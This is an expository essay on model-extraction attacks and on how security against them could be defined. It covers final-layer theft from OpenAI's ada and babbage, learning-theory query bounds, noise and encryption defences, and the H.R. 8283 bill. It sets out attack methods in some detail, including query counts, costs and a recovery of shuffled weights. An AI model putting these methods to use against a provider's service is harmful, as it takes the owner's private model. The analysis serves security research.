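*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that fits none of the four goals. The attack cost less than $20 and recovered the final layer of ada and babbage, two language models that OpenAI sold access to. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word or piece of a word. The attack recovered it up to the kind of symmetries that make exact weights impossible to determine. It also revealed that ada's internal representations were 1,024 numbers wide and babbage's were 2,048, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

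An attacker who extracts only the final layer of a commercial language model can't generate text with it. The layer alone has no meaningful fidelity or task accuracy, so the attack fails under any of the usual winning conditions. But the attacker has still taken some of the model's weights and learned a fact about its design that the owner had kept private.

A definition could count weights and let the attacker win by recovering, say, 99% of them. Liu and colleagues show that this is a poor measure, because many weights never affect an answer and a few affect a great many. In one test on a digit-reading network with about 6,700 weights, their attack missed only 19 weights that mattered, but these influenced the output on about a quarter of the input space. The test examined each layer separately and assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier ones. They propose measuring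 coverage instead, the share of inputs whose answers depend on no missing weight. Coverage works well for a nearly complete copy, but it would be zero for an attacker who recovered only the final layer.

How useful a partial copy is depends on which part of the model was recovered. Chen and colleagues recovered LeNet-5's image-processing layers but not the layers that turn their output into a label. An attacker with some labelled pictures could plausibly train the rest. But Biswas and colleagues warn that accurately recovered weights may not make a useful classifier. They had access to the original's internal values at several stages, but their copies of two photograph classifiers agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

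The owner could instead name the secrets in advance, such as the final layer or the width of the network, and the attacker would win by recovering any of them to a stated precision. This winning condition is separate from copying the model's behaviour, so a defence might prevent one but not the other. For example, rounding the scores might hide the final layer but do little to stop distillation.

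### One capability of a general model

A general language model can write programs, translate, and explain tax law, but a rival may want only the programming. Suppose programming makes up 5% of all requests, and the rival's model matches the original on all of these and on nothing else. Its fidelity is 5% over all requests and 100% over programming requests.

The formulas for fidelity and task accuracy can cover the copying of a single capability, because both contain a distribution. But the owner has to fix the distribution before the contest, and the attacker chooses which capability to copy. One solution is to publish a list of distributions, perhaps one for each capability the owner sells, and let the attacker win on any of them, so that a defence has to work for them all. Wang and colleagues' definition could also cover this kind of copying, because it lets the attacker and the owner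 measure error differently.

Agreement also has no clear meaning for text. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, and a model that samples its words partly at random often gives different answers to the same prompt. If the referee required identical text, even an exact duplicate of the model would often fail. The referee could instead compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next word, which makes sense for an attacker who wants to imitate the original closely. For the rival, running both programs to see whether they work would make more sense, but that tests task accuracy, not fidelity.

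### A customer who ends up ahead

Suppose a customer has a model that is right 85% of the time. The customer trains it further on answers from a service that is right 90% of the time, adds some data of their own, and reaches 95%. For yes-or-no questions, the improved model agrees with the service on between 85% and 95% of inputs. It would therefore not count as a copy in a contest that required 99% fidelity, and its maximum fidelity would fall further as its accuracy improved.

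The customer succeeds under the task accuracy definition, because Jagielski and colleagues define the goal as matching or exceeding the original model's accuracy. Someone who reached 95% without ever using the service would also meet this definition, so the final model alone does not show whether its maker took anything from the service.

In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues judged success by how much the attacker gained. The original model was trained on a billion Instagram images and classified 84.2% of test photographs correctly. The attacker had a much smaller public collection. A model trained on the original's outputs for some of these photographs reached 64.5%, and a similar model trained on the public labels reached 62.5%. They counted this two-point gain as a successful attack, although the attacker's model was still far less accurate than the original and would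 have failed a definition that required 80% accuracy.

### The wording of H.R. 8283

In April 2026, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would have the government list foreign entities that carry out model extraction attacks and would authorise sanctions against them. As introduced, it defines such an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that forbid using the model's outputs for this purpose.

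The definition does not require the two models to be similar. It covers a customer whose model is better than the original, because "improve" is enough. It also covers a rival who copies one capability, and the bill lets the government infer a customer's purpose from circumstances such as a concentration of queries on specific capabilities. Copying even the final layer of a language model might qualify if the attacker meant to use it to build another model, since the bill's opening statement counts weights and architectures among a model's capabilities. But someone who makes a perfect copy with the owner's permission has not carried out an attack.

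This makes the offence depend partly on contracts that companies write. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service differ between companies, change often, and forbid some conduct that poses little or no security risk. She would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities. Her definition is narrower, but it also omits any comparison of the models.

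The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. The committee amended it and voted 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the federal government to pass the bill.

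A court or an agency can work out what a customer intended from accounts, contracts and the timing of queries, but the referee in a security game has only the queries, the answers and the finished copy. Even if an owner proved that no copy could exceed 80% fidelity, a foreign company could still break the terms of service, use the answers to improve its own model, and commit the act the bill describes.

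## Why the attacker cannot be required to learn nothing

The most direct definition of security against model extraction, borrowed from semantic security in encryption, is too strong. It would require that a simulator could work out, without the lender's service, whatever an attacker can work out by using it. The lender's first answer violates this requirement. If an attacker submits an application and gets back 0.35, the simulator has to produce 0.35 without using the service. If a simulator could do that for every application, customers could run it themselves and stop paying the lender.

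Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, found that when a database publishes statistics, the user and the adversary are "one and the same", so no key separates them. A prediction service has the same problem, since the attacker is a customer and gets the same answers as everyone else.

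### From accurate answers to a copy

The lender might accept that customers learn individual scores, and only try to stop them from building a copy. A short argument suggests that even this is impossible:

1. A useful service answers accurately.
2. Each accurate answer, together with its input, is a labelled example of how the model behaves.
3. With enough labelled examples, a learner can reproduce the model.
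4. So an attacker can copy any useful service.

The claim about learners has a theorem behind it, due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, state it using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For any class and any distribution D of inputs, there is a method that sees m − 1 random examples and then predicts the answer for a new input with

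Pr[the prediction is wrong] ≤ VC dimension / m

If the lender returns only decisions, its model is a linear classifier with 20 features, and such classifiers have VC dimension 21. With m = 2,100, an attacker who has the decisions on 2,099 random applications can predict the next one with at most a 1% chance of error. Those decisions would cost 21 cents at Amazon's 2016 price.

### Where the argument can fail

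The service may be accurate only for a limited number of queries. A cap of 20 queries keeps the lender's exact weights safe from any single customer, but a broker who handles 50 applications a week would reach the cap in the first week.

How low the cap must be depends on what the service returns. According to *HE-OFT* (2026), which fine-tunes a model for several parties under encryption, an attacker copying a final layer with 768 inputs needs 769 queries if the service returns raw scores and between 12,000 and 200,000 if it returns labels. A cap of 1,000 would stop the attack that uses labels but not the one that uses scores. The owner also has to keep attackers from opening extra accounts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) proposes strong proofs of identity for this, although they wouldn't stop two real customers from sharing answers.

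The lender could also give some wrong answers on purpose. *HE-OFT* cites a theorem that if a server answers wrongly with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half, the errors multiply the cost of extraction by at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithm. If one decision in ten is wrong, 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 12.5. The lender would treat a tenth of its applicants unfairly, and an attack that had cost 20 cents would then cost a few dollars, or perhaps a few tens of dollars.

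The attacker may lack suitable inputs, though this is hardly an obstacle with the lender, because an application is a list of 20 numbers and anyone can make one up. Medical scans are harder to invent, and the theorem applies only if the examples come from D, the distribution on which the copy has to work. But a service is useful only to customers who have the kind of inputs it handles well, so a genuine customer who decides to copy it already has some, though perhaps not many. A credit union that sends the lender 200 applications a year would have an error bound of 21/201, or about 10%, after the first year.

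Finally, the model may be hard to learn. The theorem concerns the number of examples, not computing time, and Christiano and colleagues point out that its prediction method takes exponential time. If the lender's model were as hard to learn as a secure cipher, the lender could safely answer any number of queries, but an attacker can learn it by solving 21 linear equations, which is easy.

None of these objections makes it possible to require that the attacker learn nothing, but they do change the argument's conclusion. An attacker can copy a useful service if they have enough accurate answers on suitable inputs and enough computing time. A definition has to state how much of each the attacker gets.

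### A theorem about unlimited queries

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, proved a formal version of the argument. OML is a scheme for letting customers run a model on their own computers while its owner controls each use. The customer needs a permission token from the owner for every input, and without a valid token the program gives poor answers. Cheng and colleagues define resistance to extraction with a game:

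1. The attacker receives the program and may obtain N authorised answers.
2. The attacker outputs a stand-alone model M′.
3. The challenger draws a new input x* from D.
4. The attacker wins if M′(x*) is within a stated tolerance of the original's answer.

The scheme is secure if every attacker with a given running time and a given N has at most a stated probability of winning.

Their first theorem is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the attacker queries every one and stores the answers in a table. If there are infinitely many, the attacker queries random inputs and then picks, from a class that contains the original function, the one that best fits the answers. The expected error shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. Neither attack uses the program's code, so the theorem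 applies equally to an ordinary prediction service.

By itself, this shouldn't worry the lender much. If each of its 20 features could take ten values, the table would have 10²⁰ rows and cost ten quadrillion dollars at Amazon's price. Cheng and colleagues therefore also give a number of answers that is enough for copying to succeed. To get the mean squared error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker needs at most

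N = C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where C is an unspecified constant and d is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions that return numbers. They conclude that the owner must keep N below a bound of this form.

For the lender's model, d is 21. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of about 240,000C answers, but an attacker who receives exact probabilities needs only 21. An owner who exceeds the bound is insecure, and staying below it does not guarantee security.

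In another theorem, Cheng and colleagues argue that an OML scheme can resist extraction if it scrambles the program strongly enough. But the scrambling only stops the attacker from removing the program's permission check. The attacker can still learn from authorised answers, so the theorem can't protect the lender's model once N reaches 21.

### Nothing leaks beyond the output

Cryptographers have definitions for keeping one party's data secret while another party uses it. In secure computation, several parties compute a result from their private data and learn nothing except the result. In this setting, the lender's customer would learn the score but nothing else about the weights, and the lender wouldn't see the application. As Dwork and Naor observe, this guarantee doesn't protect the secret if the result itself reveals it.

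*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this type for language models that run partly on untrusted computers. A trusted party, Charlie, holds one part of the model, and an untrusted party, David, holds the rest and does most of the computing. The protocol is secure if a simulator given only the input, the model's output and David's part of the model can reproduce everything David sees. A naive protocol fails because David sees the numbers that enter and leave each layer, which give him linear equations for Charlie's weights. In the secure protocol, Charlie adds random numbers to the values he sends to David and cancels their effect afterwards.

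This hides a lot in a model with many layers. The lender's model has only one layer, and each output gives the same kind of linear equation. David could write down 21 inputs and their outputs and solve for the weights, but the protocol would still count as secure because the simulator receives those outputs too.

Jain and colleagues also define when it is safe to give David his part of the model. An attacker who has that part and can query the model must do about as well as some attacker who can only query it. Taken literally, this definition makes it safe for the lender to hand over its whole model, because an attacker who can only query it recovers the same weights anyway.

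The definition suits the aim of Jain and colleagues, who set out to prevent leaks beyond what ordinary queries reveal. *Gecko* (2026), a system for making predictions on encrypted data, likewise explicitly accepts that ordinary queries may be enough to replicate any prediction service, and it classes the probabilities it returns as an intended disclosure. Encryption can also make copying harder to stop. *HE-OFT* notes that several existing defences inspect the queries, which a server can't do if they are encrypted.

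### Programs that customers can hold

Obfuscation is for owners who give customers the program itself. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, first presented in 2001) calls the result a virtual black box if the code is no more useful than query access. If an efficient algorithm can compute something from the code, another efficient algorithm must be able to compute it just by running the program on inputs of its choice.

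Barak and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only what queries to it would reveal. They constructed programs that cannot feasibly be reconstructed from queries, but whose source code anyone can recover from any working version, however scrambled. This limits the protection a vendor can give software it distributes, but it doesn't affect a lender that keeps its model on its own server. The lender's customers already have only query access, so perfect obfuscation would give it no further protection.

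A customer who receives an obfuscated program can still copy it and sell the copies. Copy protection is supposed to prevent this, but it is impossible for ordinary software because anyone who can read information can copy it. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, asked whether quantum states could do better, since physics forbids a general method of copying them. The owner would give the customer a quantum state that lets them evaluate a function f but not make more such states.

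If f is learnable from its answers, copy protection fails for what Aaronson calls "trivial reasons": the customer can run the program on enough inputs, learn f, and write an ordinary program for it. Aaronson also proved that learnability is the only obstacle, at least in an idealised setting where everyone can use a certain quantum black box but nobody can open it. In the proof, a simulator gives the pirate a stand-in for the quantum program, so that any successful pirate can be used to learn f from queries alone. For technical reasons, the theorem covers only pirates who more than double the number of working programs. Copy protection therefore can't solve the lender's problem, because it works only for functions that customers couldn't have learned from the answers.

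A one-time program lets a customer run a function on one input of their choice and never again. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that software alone can't enforce this limit, because the customer can copy the program before running it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, who proposed one-time programs in 2008, relied on a hardware device that holds two secret strings, releases whichever one the customer picks, and then destroys itself. Encoding the program in a quantum state doesn't help if the function is deterministic. Reading an answer that was certain in advance doesn't disturb the state, so the customer can restore the program and run it again.

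The lender can limit queries more easily, by counting them on its server. But one-time programs also show how a definition that limits the simulator to one query can fail. Gupte and colleagues describe a randomised function that a single ordinary query doesn't reveal, although its one-time program leaks the whole function. Under one of their definitions, the program still counts as secure, because the simulator gets a slightly more powerful kind of query that also lets it learn the whole function. Gupte and colleagues call such security "meaningless". The lender's model has the same problem under any definition that lets the simulator send 21 queries.

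### Telling two models apart

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a definition for encrypted inference that follows the encryption game instead of using simulators. The paper studies systems such as SAFHIRE, in which the server computes each layer's weighted sums on encrypted numbers. The customer decrypts the results, applies the simple non-linear step, and encrypts them again for the next layer. Because the customer would otherwise see each layer's exact output, SAFHIRE shuffles the outputs into a secret order. The encryption also adds a little noise.

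In Kim and Lee's game, the attacker picks two models. The challenger secretly chooses one of them at random and lets the attacker query it, and the attacker guesses which one it is. The advantage is

|2 · Pr[the guess is right] − 1|

so blind guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. The two models have to differ in more than the order of their weights, since the system is meant to hide that order and nothing in the attack depends on it.

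The attacker can win every time. Suppose a layer has three outputs, all its values are multiples of 0.1, and the weights on the first input are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The attacker sends a 1 for the first input and zeros for the rest, and gets back 0.52, 0.29 and −0.08. The noise has to stay below 0.05, or honest customers would decrypt wrong values, so rounding removes it and leaves 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the exact weights in an unknown order. Repeating this for every input gives the attacker enough information to tell the two models apart.

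Kim and Lee recovered the shuffled weights of all 21 layers of a small image classifier without error, using 5,712 queries. With 100 times the permitted noise, they could still identify each of 20 trained networks, and the classifier's accuracy was unchanged at 82.2%. With 1,000 times the permitted noise, they identified only one of the 20, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. SAFHIRE relied on a privacy guarantee that compares two inputs to the same model, whereas the game compares two models on the same input. Kim and Lee proved that the attacker's advantage in the game is 1 regardless of the guarantee for inputs.

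The game is a good test of a protocol that reveals its inner layers, but an ordinary prediction service would fail it even if it revealed only its answers. Suppose the attacker picks two lenders' models that score a known applicant at 0.35 and 0.40. The attacker submits that application, reads the score and names the lender, which gives an advantage of 1 after one query that any customer might send. The attacker hasn't copied anything, because they had both models before the game began.

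Identifying a model can be easy in practice too. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that tells 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions, which is far too few to build a copy of any of them.

The original game fails every accurate service whose models differ on a known input. One could repair it by allowing only pairs of models that agree on every query the attacker sends. A service that reveals only its answers would then always pass, because the attacker would see the same answers whichever model the challenger chose. But it would pass even if the attacker computed every weight from 21 queries, so the repaired game does not rule out copying through ordinary answers.

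### Dalenius's goal and its replacement

Statisticians faced a similar problem with databases. In 1977, Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

A database of the average heights of women of different nationalities illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that exact heights are sensitive, and somebody hears that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little from the remark alone, but if they can also look up the average, they learn her exact height.

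The proof constructs a remark of this kind for any useful database. Users of such a database learn some facts that they couldn't have guessed. Suppose a helper who knows the whole database wants to give away a secret about somebody, which in binary is 1011. The helper uses the facts to derive a key of the same length, say 0110, and publishes a 1 wherever the secret and the key differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. To anyone without access to the database, 1101 looks random. A user of the database can derive the same key from the facts and recover 1011. This still works if the database's answers are noisy but roughly right, because the helper can add information that corrects the errors.

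Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", since few people receive such a hint. They conclude only that a definition must deal with what the attacker knows from other sources. Someone attacking the lender's service doesn't need a hint, because the service's answers alone determine the model.

Dwork and McSherry responded by replacing the absolute goal with a relative one. The remark gives away Terry Gross's height even if she isn't in the database, so she couldn't have protected herself by staying out of it. Their definition, differential privacy, therefore compares what happens with and without one person's record. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

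Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If an insurer who consults the database would reject Gross with 10% probability when her record is absent, the probability is at most about 11% when it is present. She may still be rejected, but her record has little effect on the risk.

The lender could use differential privacy to protect its past borrowers. K would be the training procedure, and it would be about as likely to produce any given set of weights with or without a particular borrower's loan. The lender could then publish all 20 weights and the intercept without breaking the guarantee. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point, that differential privacy limits what an attacker can infer about the training records but doesn't hide how the model behaves.

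Adding noise works for databases because the secret and the useful information are different. One woman's height barely affects a national average, so a little noise can hide her height and leave the average almost intact. But the lender's customers pay for the values of the same function the attacker wants, so noise that hides the function from the attacker also hides it from the customers.

A definition of security against model extraction could still offer a relative guarantee, comparing an attacker who uses the service with one who doesn't, or with one who has a weaker form of access. But it couldn't require the two attackers to do almost equally well, which is the kind of guarantee differential privacy gives for a single record. Differential privacy protects groups less. For 50 people and ε = 0.1, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Dwork and Naor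 accept this because a database is meant to reveal facts about large groups. The lender's model is more like the whole population than like one person in it, since there is no service without the model. The definition therefore has to let the attacker gain something from the answers, and state how much.

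## Which models are hard to learn from their answers

An attacker can recover the lender's whole model from 21 answers, but a secure cipher's outputs don't help anyone predict the next one, no matter how many they see. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that learning theorists had long been working out where other functions fall between these extremes.

They define extraction through an experiment:

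1. The owner holds a model f* from a class F that everybody knows, such as all linear classifiers with 20 features.
2. The attacker sends up to q inputs of their own choosing and receives f*(x) for each.
3. The attacker outputs a copy.
4. The attacker wins if the copy's error, by a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε.

An ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ is one that wins with probability at least γ, whichever model in F the owner holds.

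A learner who uses membership queries chooses inputs and sees the model's answers, as an extraction attacker does. So any algorithm that learns F from q such queries, and fails with probability at most δ, is also an extraction attack with confidence 1 − δ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one such algorithm from the learning literature to copy a linear classifier trained on breast cancer data. The attack took 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's method took more than 900.

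### Adding noise to the answers

This paper also proves the bound of 8/(1 − 2ρ)² on what an owner gains by giving wrong answers at random. In the proof, the attacker runs an ordinary query learner but sends each input many times and keeps the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the majority of 21 answers is wrong less than once in 700,000 inputs. Sending each input 21 times would increase the label-only attack on the lender from about 2,050 queries to about 43,000, which would cost $4.30. Better algorithms do not need to repeat every query. With 40% of the answers wrong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a classifier with 64 features for $3.65, compared with nine cents when every answer was right.

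The proof needs fresh noise each time an input is repeated. If the server stores its first answer to each input, it will repeat the same mistake, and the majority vote achieves nothing. But storing answers wouldn't protect the lender, because the attacker can send different inputs and treat the mistakes as noisy data. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), describes an efficient method by Blum and colleagues that learns linear classifiers despite random label errors at any rate below one half.

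Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe a server that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Clear-cut applicants nearly always get the usual decision, while decisions for applicants near the boundary are close to coin flips. This noise hinders efficient query learners, which send most of their inputs close to the boundary, and the ones that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried failed.

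A cruder attack worked, in which the attacker sends random inputs, multiplies each by its answer (+1 or −1) and averages the results. The parts unrelated to the model's weights cancel out, so the average points in the direction of the weights. A rough copy, with an error of 0.1, took up to 10,000 queries, and a copy with an error of 0.001 took about 10 million. The price of an accurate copy therefore rose from cents to around $1,000, which is a real gain for the owner but would not stop a competitor.

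If an efficient query learner exists for a class, and each answer is correct with probability clearly above one half, noise only multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs. A proof that no efficient attacker can succeed has to start from a class that no algorithm can learn efficiently from queries.

### Functions that look random

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed such a class in the 1980s. A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s for each secret key s. Anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell f_s from a table filled in by coin flips. Formally, for a randomly chosen key and every efficient algorithm A that may send queries,

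|Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries f_s] − Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries a truly random function]| is negligible

It follows that no efficient learner can learn f_s. Suppose one could produce copies that were right 90% of the time. We could run it on an unknown function and test the copy on fresh inputs. The copy would score about 90% if the function were pseudorandom, but only about 50% if it were truly random, because a random function's answers to old inputs contain no information about its answers to new ones. This test would distinguish the two kinds of function, which the definition rules out.

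The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Some assumption is unavoidable, because the answers contain enough information to identify the key. With a 128-bit key, 200 answers almost certainly fit only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and the difficulty is finding it. If P equalled NP, so that every problem with easily checked solutions were easy to solve, the attacker could find the key efficiently. Any proof that a class is hard in this sense therefore assumes at least that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

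*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that a typical class of circuits either contains pseudorandom functions or can be learned in sub-exponential time, if the learner may be a different circuit for each input size. Sub-exponential time can still be too long in practice, so a class without pseudorandom functions isn't necessarily easy to copy.

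In 1995, Angluin and Kharitonov studied when membership queries help a learner. They considered DNF formulas, which are rules made of alternatives, such as "approve if income is high and there is no debt, or if the applicant owns a home and has been in the same job for ten years". If there are one-way functions that even small circuits designed for each input size cannot invert, then either an efficient learner can learn these formulas from random examples alone, or no efficient learner can learn them even with queries. Roughly, the proof gives the inputs that matter a digital signature that the learner can't forge, so querying invented inputs doesn't help. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) adds a second assumption, for instance that certain random logic puzzles are hard, and concludes that regular expressions (patterns for searching text) cannot be learned efficiently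 even with queries.

These results concern learners that must succeed under every distribution of inputs. If the copy only has to be accurate on uniformly random inputs, an algorithm Jackson published in 1997 learns DNF formulas efficiently from queries. How hard a class is to copy can therefore depend on which inputs the copy has to get right.

Some neural networks are hard to copy even on simple random inputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved this for networks of some fixed depth, with neurons of the usual kind that output zero or a positive number. The learner may query any real-valued input and needs only a small average error on normally distributed ones. The theorem requires one of two standard cryptographic assumptions:

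- **Decisional Diffie–Hellman:** in a suitable group, nobody who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ can efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
- **Learning with errors:** nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations, in arithmetic modulo some number, when each equation contains a small random error.

The proof hides a pseudorandom function inside a network. The network converts each input number to a bit according to its sign and computes the function on the bits. If a number is too close to zero to convert reliably, the network outputs zero. A learner who queries this network learns nothing they couldn't have worked out by querying the pseudorandom function.

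Networks with one hidden layer are easier to learn, and *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for them. Chen and colleagues left open at what depth, between one hidden layer and the fixed depth in their result, learning becomes hard.

### Trees and language models

Decision trees are among the easier models to learn. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm needs only the labels of inputs that the attacker chooses, with every feature filled in. If we write every yes or no as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of features is their product. Any yes/no function of 20 yes/no features is a weighted sum of the 2²⁰ (about a million) parities. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most s, so a small tree has only a few large weights, and the attacker has to find those.

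The algorithm splits the parities into those that include the first feature and those that don't. It uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared weights in each group and drops any group whose total is too small to contain a large weight. Then it splits the remaining groups by the second feature, and so on. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most 100 groups at a time can total 0.01 or more, which keeps the search manageable.

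The resulting copy is accurate on uniformly random inputs but may be inaccurate on real loan applications, which are not uniformly random. Bshouty's algorithm removes this limitation for an attacker who also has some real applications. It repeatedly builds a copy and searches for an application on which the copy and the service disagree.

In their own experiments on trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a different label-only method. Copying a tree trained on census data took 244,188 queries and cost about $24. An older attack needed 18,323 queries, but it relied on a service that accepted incomplete inputs and revealed which leaf each input reached.

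How hard a language model is to learn depends partly on what the service returns. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024), the attacker sends the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation. For beginnings of a given length, a table can have a column for each beginning and a row for each possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank at most S if, for every length, S of the columns are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. S numbers are then enough to summarise how a beginning affects the probabilities of what follows.

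Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can copy any such model using a number of queries and a running time that are both polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy and the original differ by at most η in the probability they assign to any set of texts. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it requires the model to have low rank, which Liu and Moitra don't show for modern language models.

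Modern models seem to have a related property. Before choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score for each candidate. This score, called a logit, is the logarithm of the candidate's probability, up to an additive constant. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of these scores have approximately low rank in a wide range of models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

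Six weeks later, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they gave a polynomial-time algorithm for copying models with this property. The attacker may send any text and receives the log-probability of every possible next token. Even a model of logit rank 2 can be infeasible to learn from random texts alone, assuming that learning parities with noise is hard. A service that returns only sampled text doesn't provide the log-probabilities the algorithm needs. An attacker could try to estimate them by sampling, but a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples.

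The theorem also requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to shrink like 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. Golowich and colleagues found that it shrank more slowly in OLMo2-1b, a small open language model, like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error would take a rank 1,024 times as large. A simplified version of the algorithm did produce a rank-4,000 copy of a tiny story-writing model, though one of the copy's stories contained the nonsensical phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper".

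### One hard model in a class

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an extraction attack as one that works against every model in a class F. If security means only that no such attack is efficient, F is secure when every efficient attacker fails against at least one model in it. Attackers might still be able to copy nearly all the models that anyone would train.

NP-hardness proofs are especially easy to over-read in this way. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to check a model for bias, offers such a proof as protection against extraction. The proof turns a known NP-hard problem into one of choosing at most B queries that tell all the candidate models apart. The limit of B queries is what makes this hard. In the cases the proof constructs, an attacker could send every permitted query, one for each test in the original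 problem, and learn everything any selection could reveal.

Pseudorandom functions are better in this respect, because the key is random and all but a negligible share of the functions are hard to learn. But training a model on loan records doesn't produce a pseudorandom function. Chen and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Ito and colleagues' successful label-only attacks on small trained networks, because those networks had no pseudorandom function built into them. In a definition meant for deployed models, the owner would choose f* by running a real training procedure on real data, and the definition would measure how often the attacker wins against the resulting models. None of these hardness theorems covers models chosen that way.

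### Polynomial time and the attacker's bill

A polynomial bound on the number of queries gives little information about an attack's cost. For a language model with rank 1,000, a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of 1,000 tokens, the product of these numbers is 5 × 10¹⁰. At Amazon's 2016 price, Liu and Moitra's attack would cost $5 million if it needed that many queries and $250 quadrillion if it needed the square of that number. Both counts are polynomial, and the theorem as they state it doesn't give the exponents.

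A running time that grows faster than any polynomial can still be short for small trees. The best general method for learning trees from random examples alone takes time n^O(log s) for n features and s leaves. With 20 features and 16 leaves, 20^(log₂ 16) is only 160,000.

Exact query counts exist for a few simple models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head, the component of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The head has a d × d matrix of weights and a separate list of d weights. Queries with one token reveal the list. For queries with two tokens, the head's formula reduces to σ, the same function the lender uses, and the attacker can invert it to get linear equations for the matrix. The attack takes d + d² queries in total.

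Real attention layers have several heads, and different weights can produce identical outputs. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) recover everything that the outputs determine about H distinct heads with 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For 12 heads and d = 768, that is 28,311,529 queries, or about $2,800. However, their attacker can send any list of real numbers as a token and receives the exact output of a single layer. A commercial service accepts only text and passes it through many layers, so its owner can't use this count to set a query cap.

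To set a safe cap on queries, an owner needs a lower bound on the number that any attack requires. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* suggests that such bounds could tell owners how many queries to allow each user. One bound requires no assumptions, because q yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^q models. If the lender returns only decisions, an attacker can determine the 20 weights and the intercept only up to a common factor, which leaves 20 numbers to find. If each could take 1,000 values, there are 1,000²⁰ possibilities, and telling them all apart takes at least 200 queries, at a total cost of at least two cents.

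### The owner learned the model too

Any trained model was itself learned from data, which seems to suggest that trained models can't be hard to learn. The owner's algorithm found the model in a feasible time, so an attacker could use the service to label some inputs and run the same algorithm on them. By this argument, only functions designed to be hard to learn, such as ciphers, are safe from copying.

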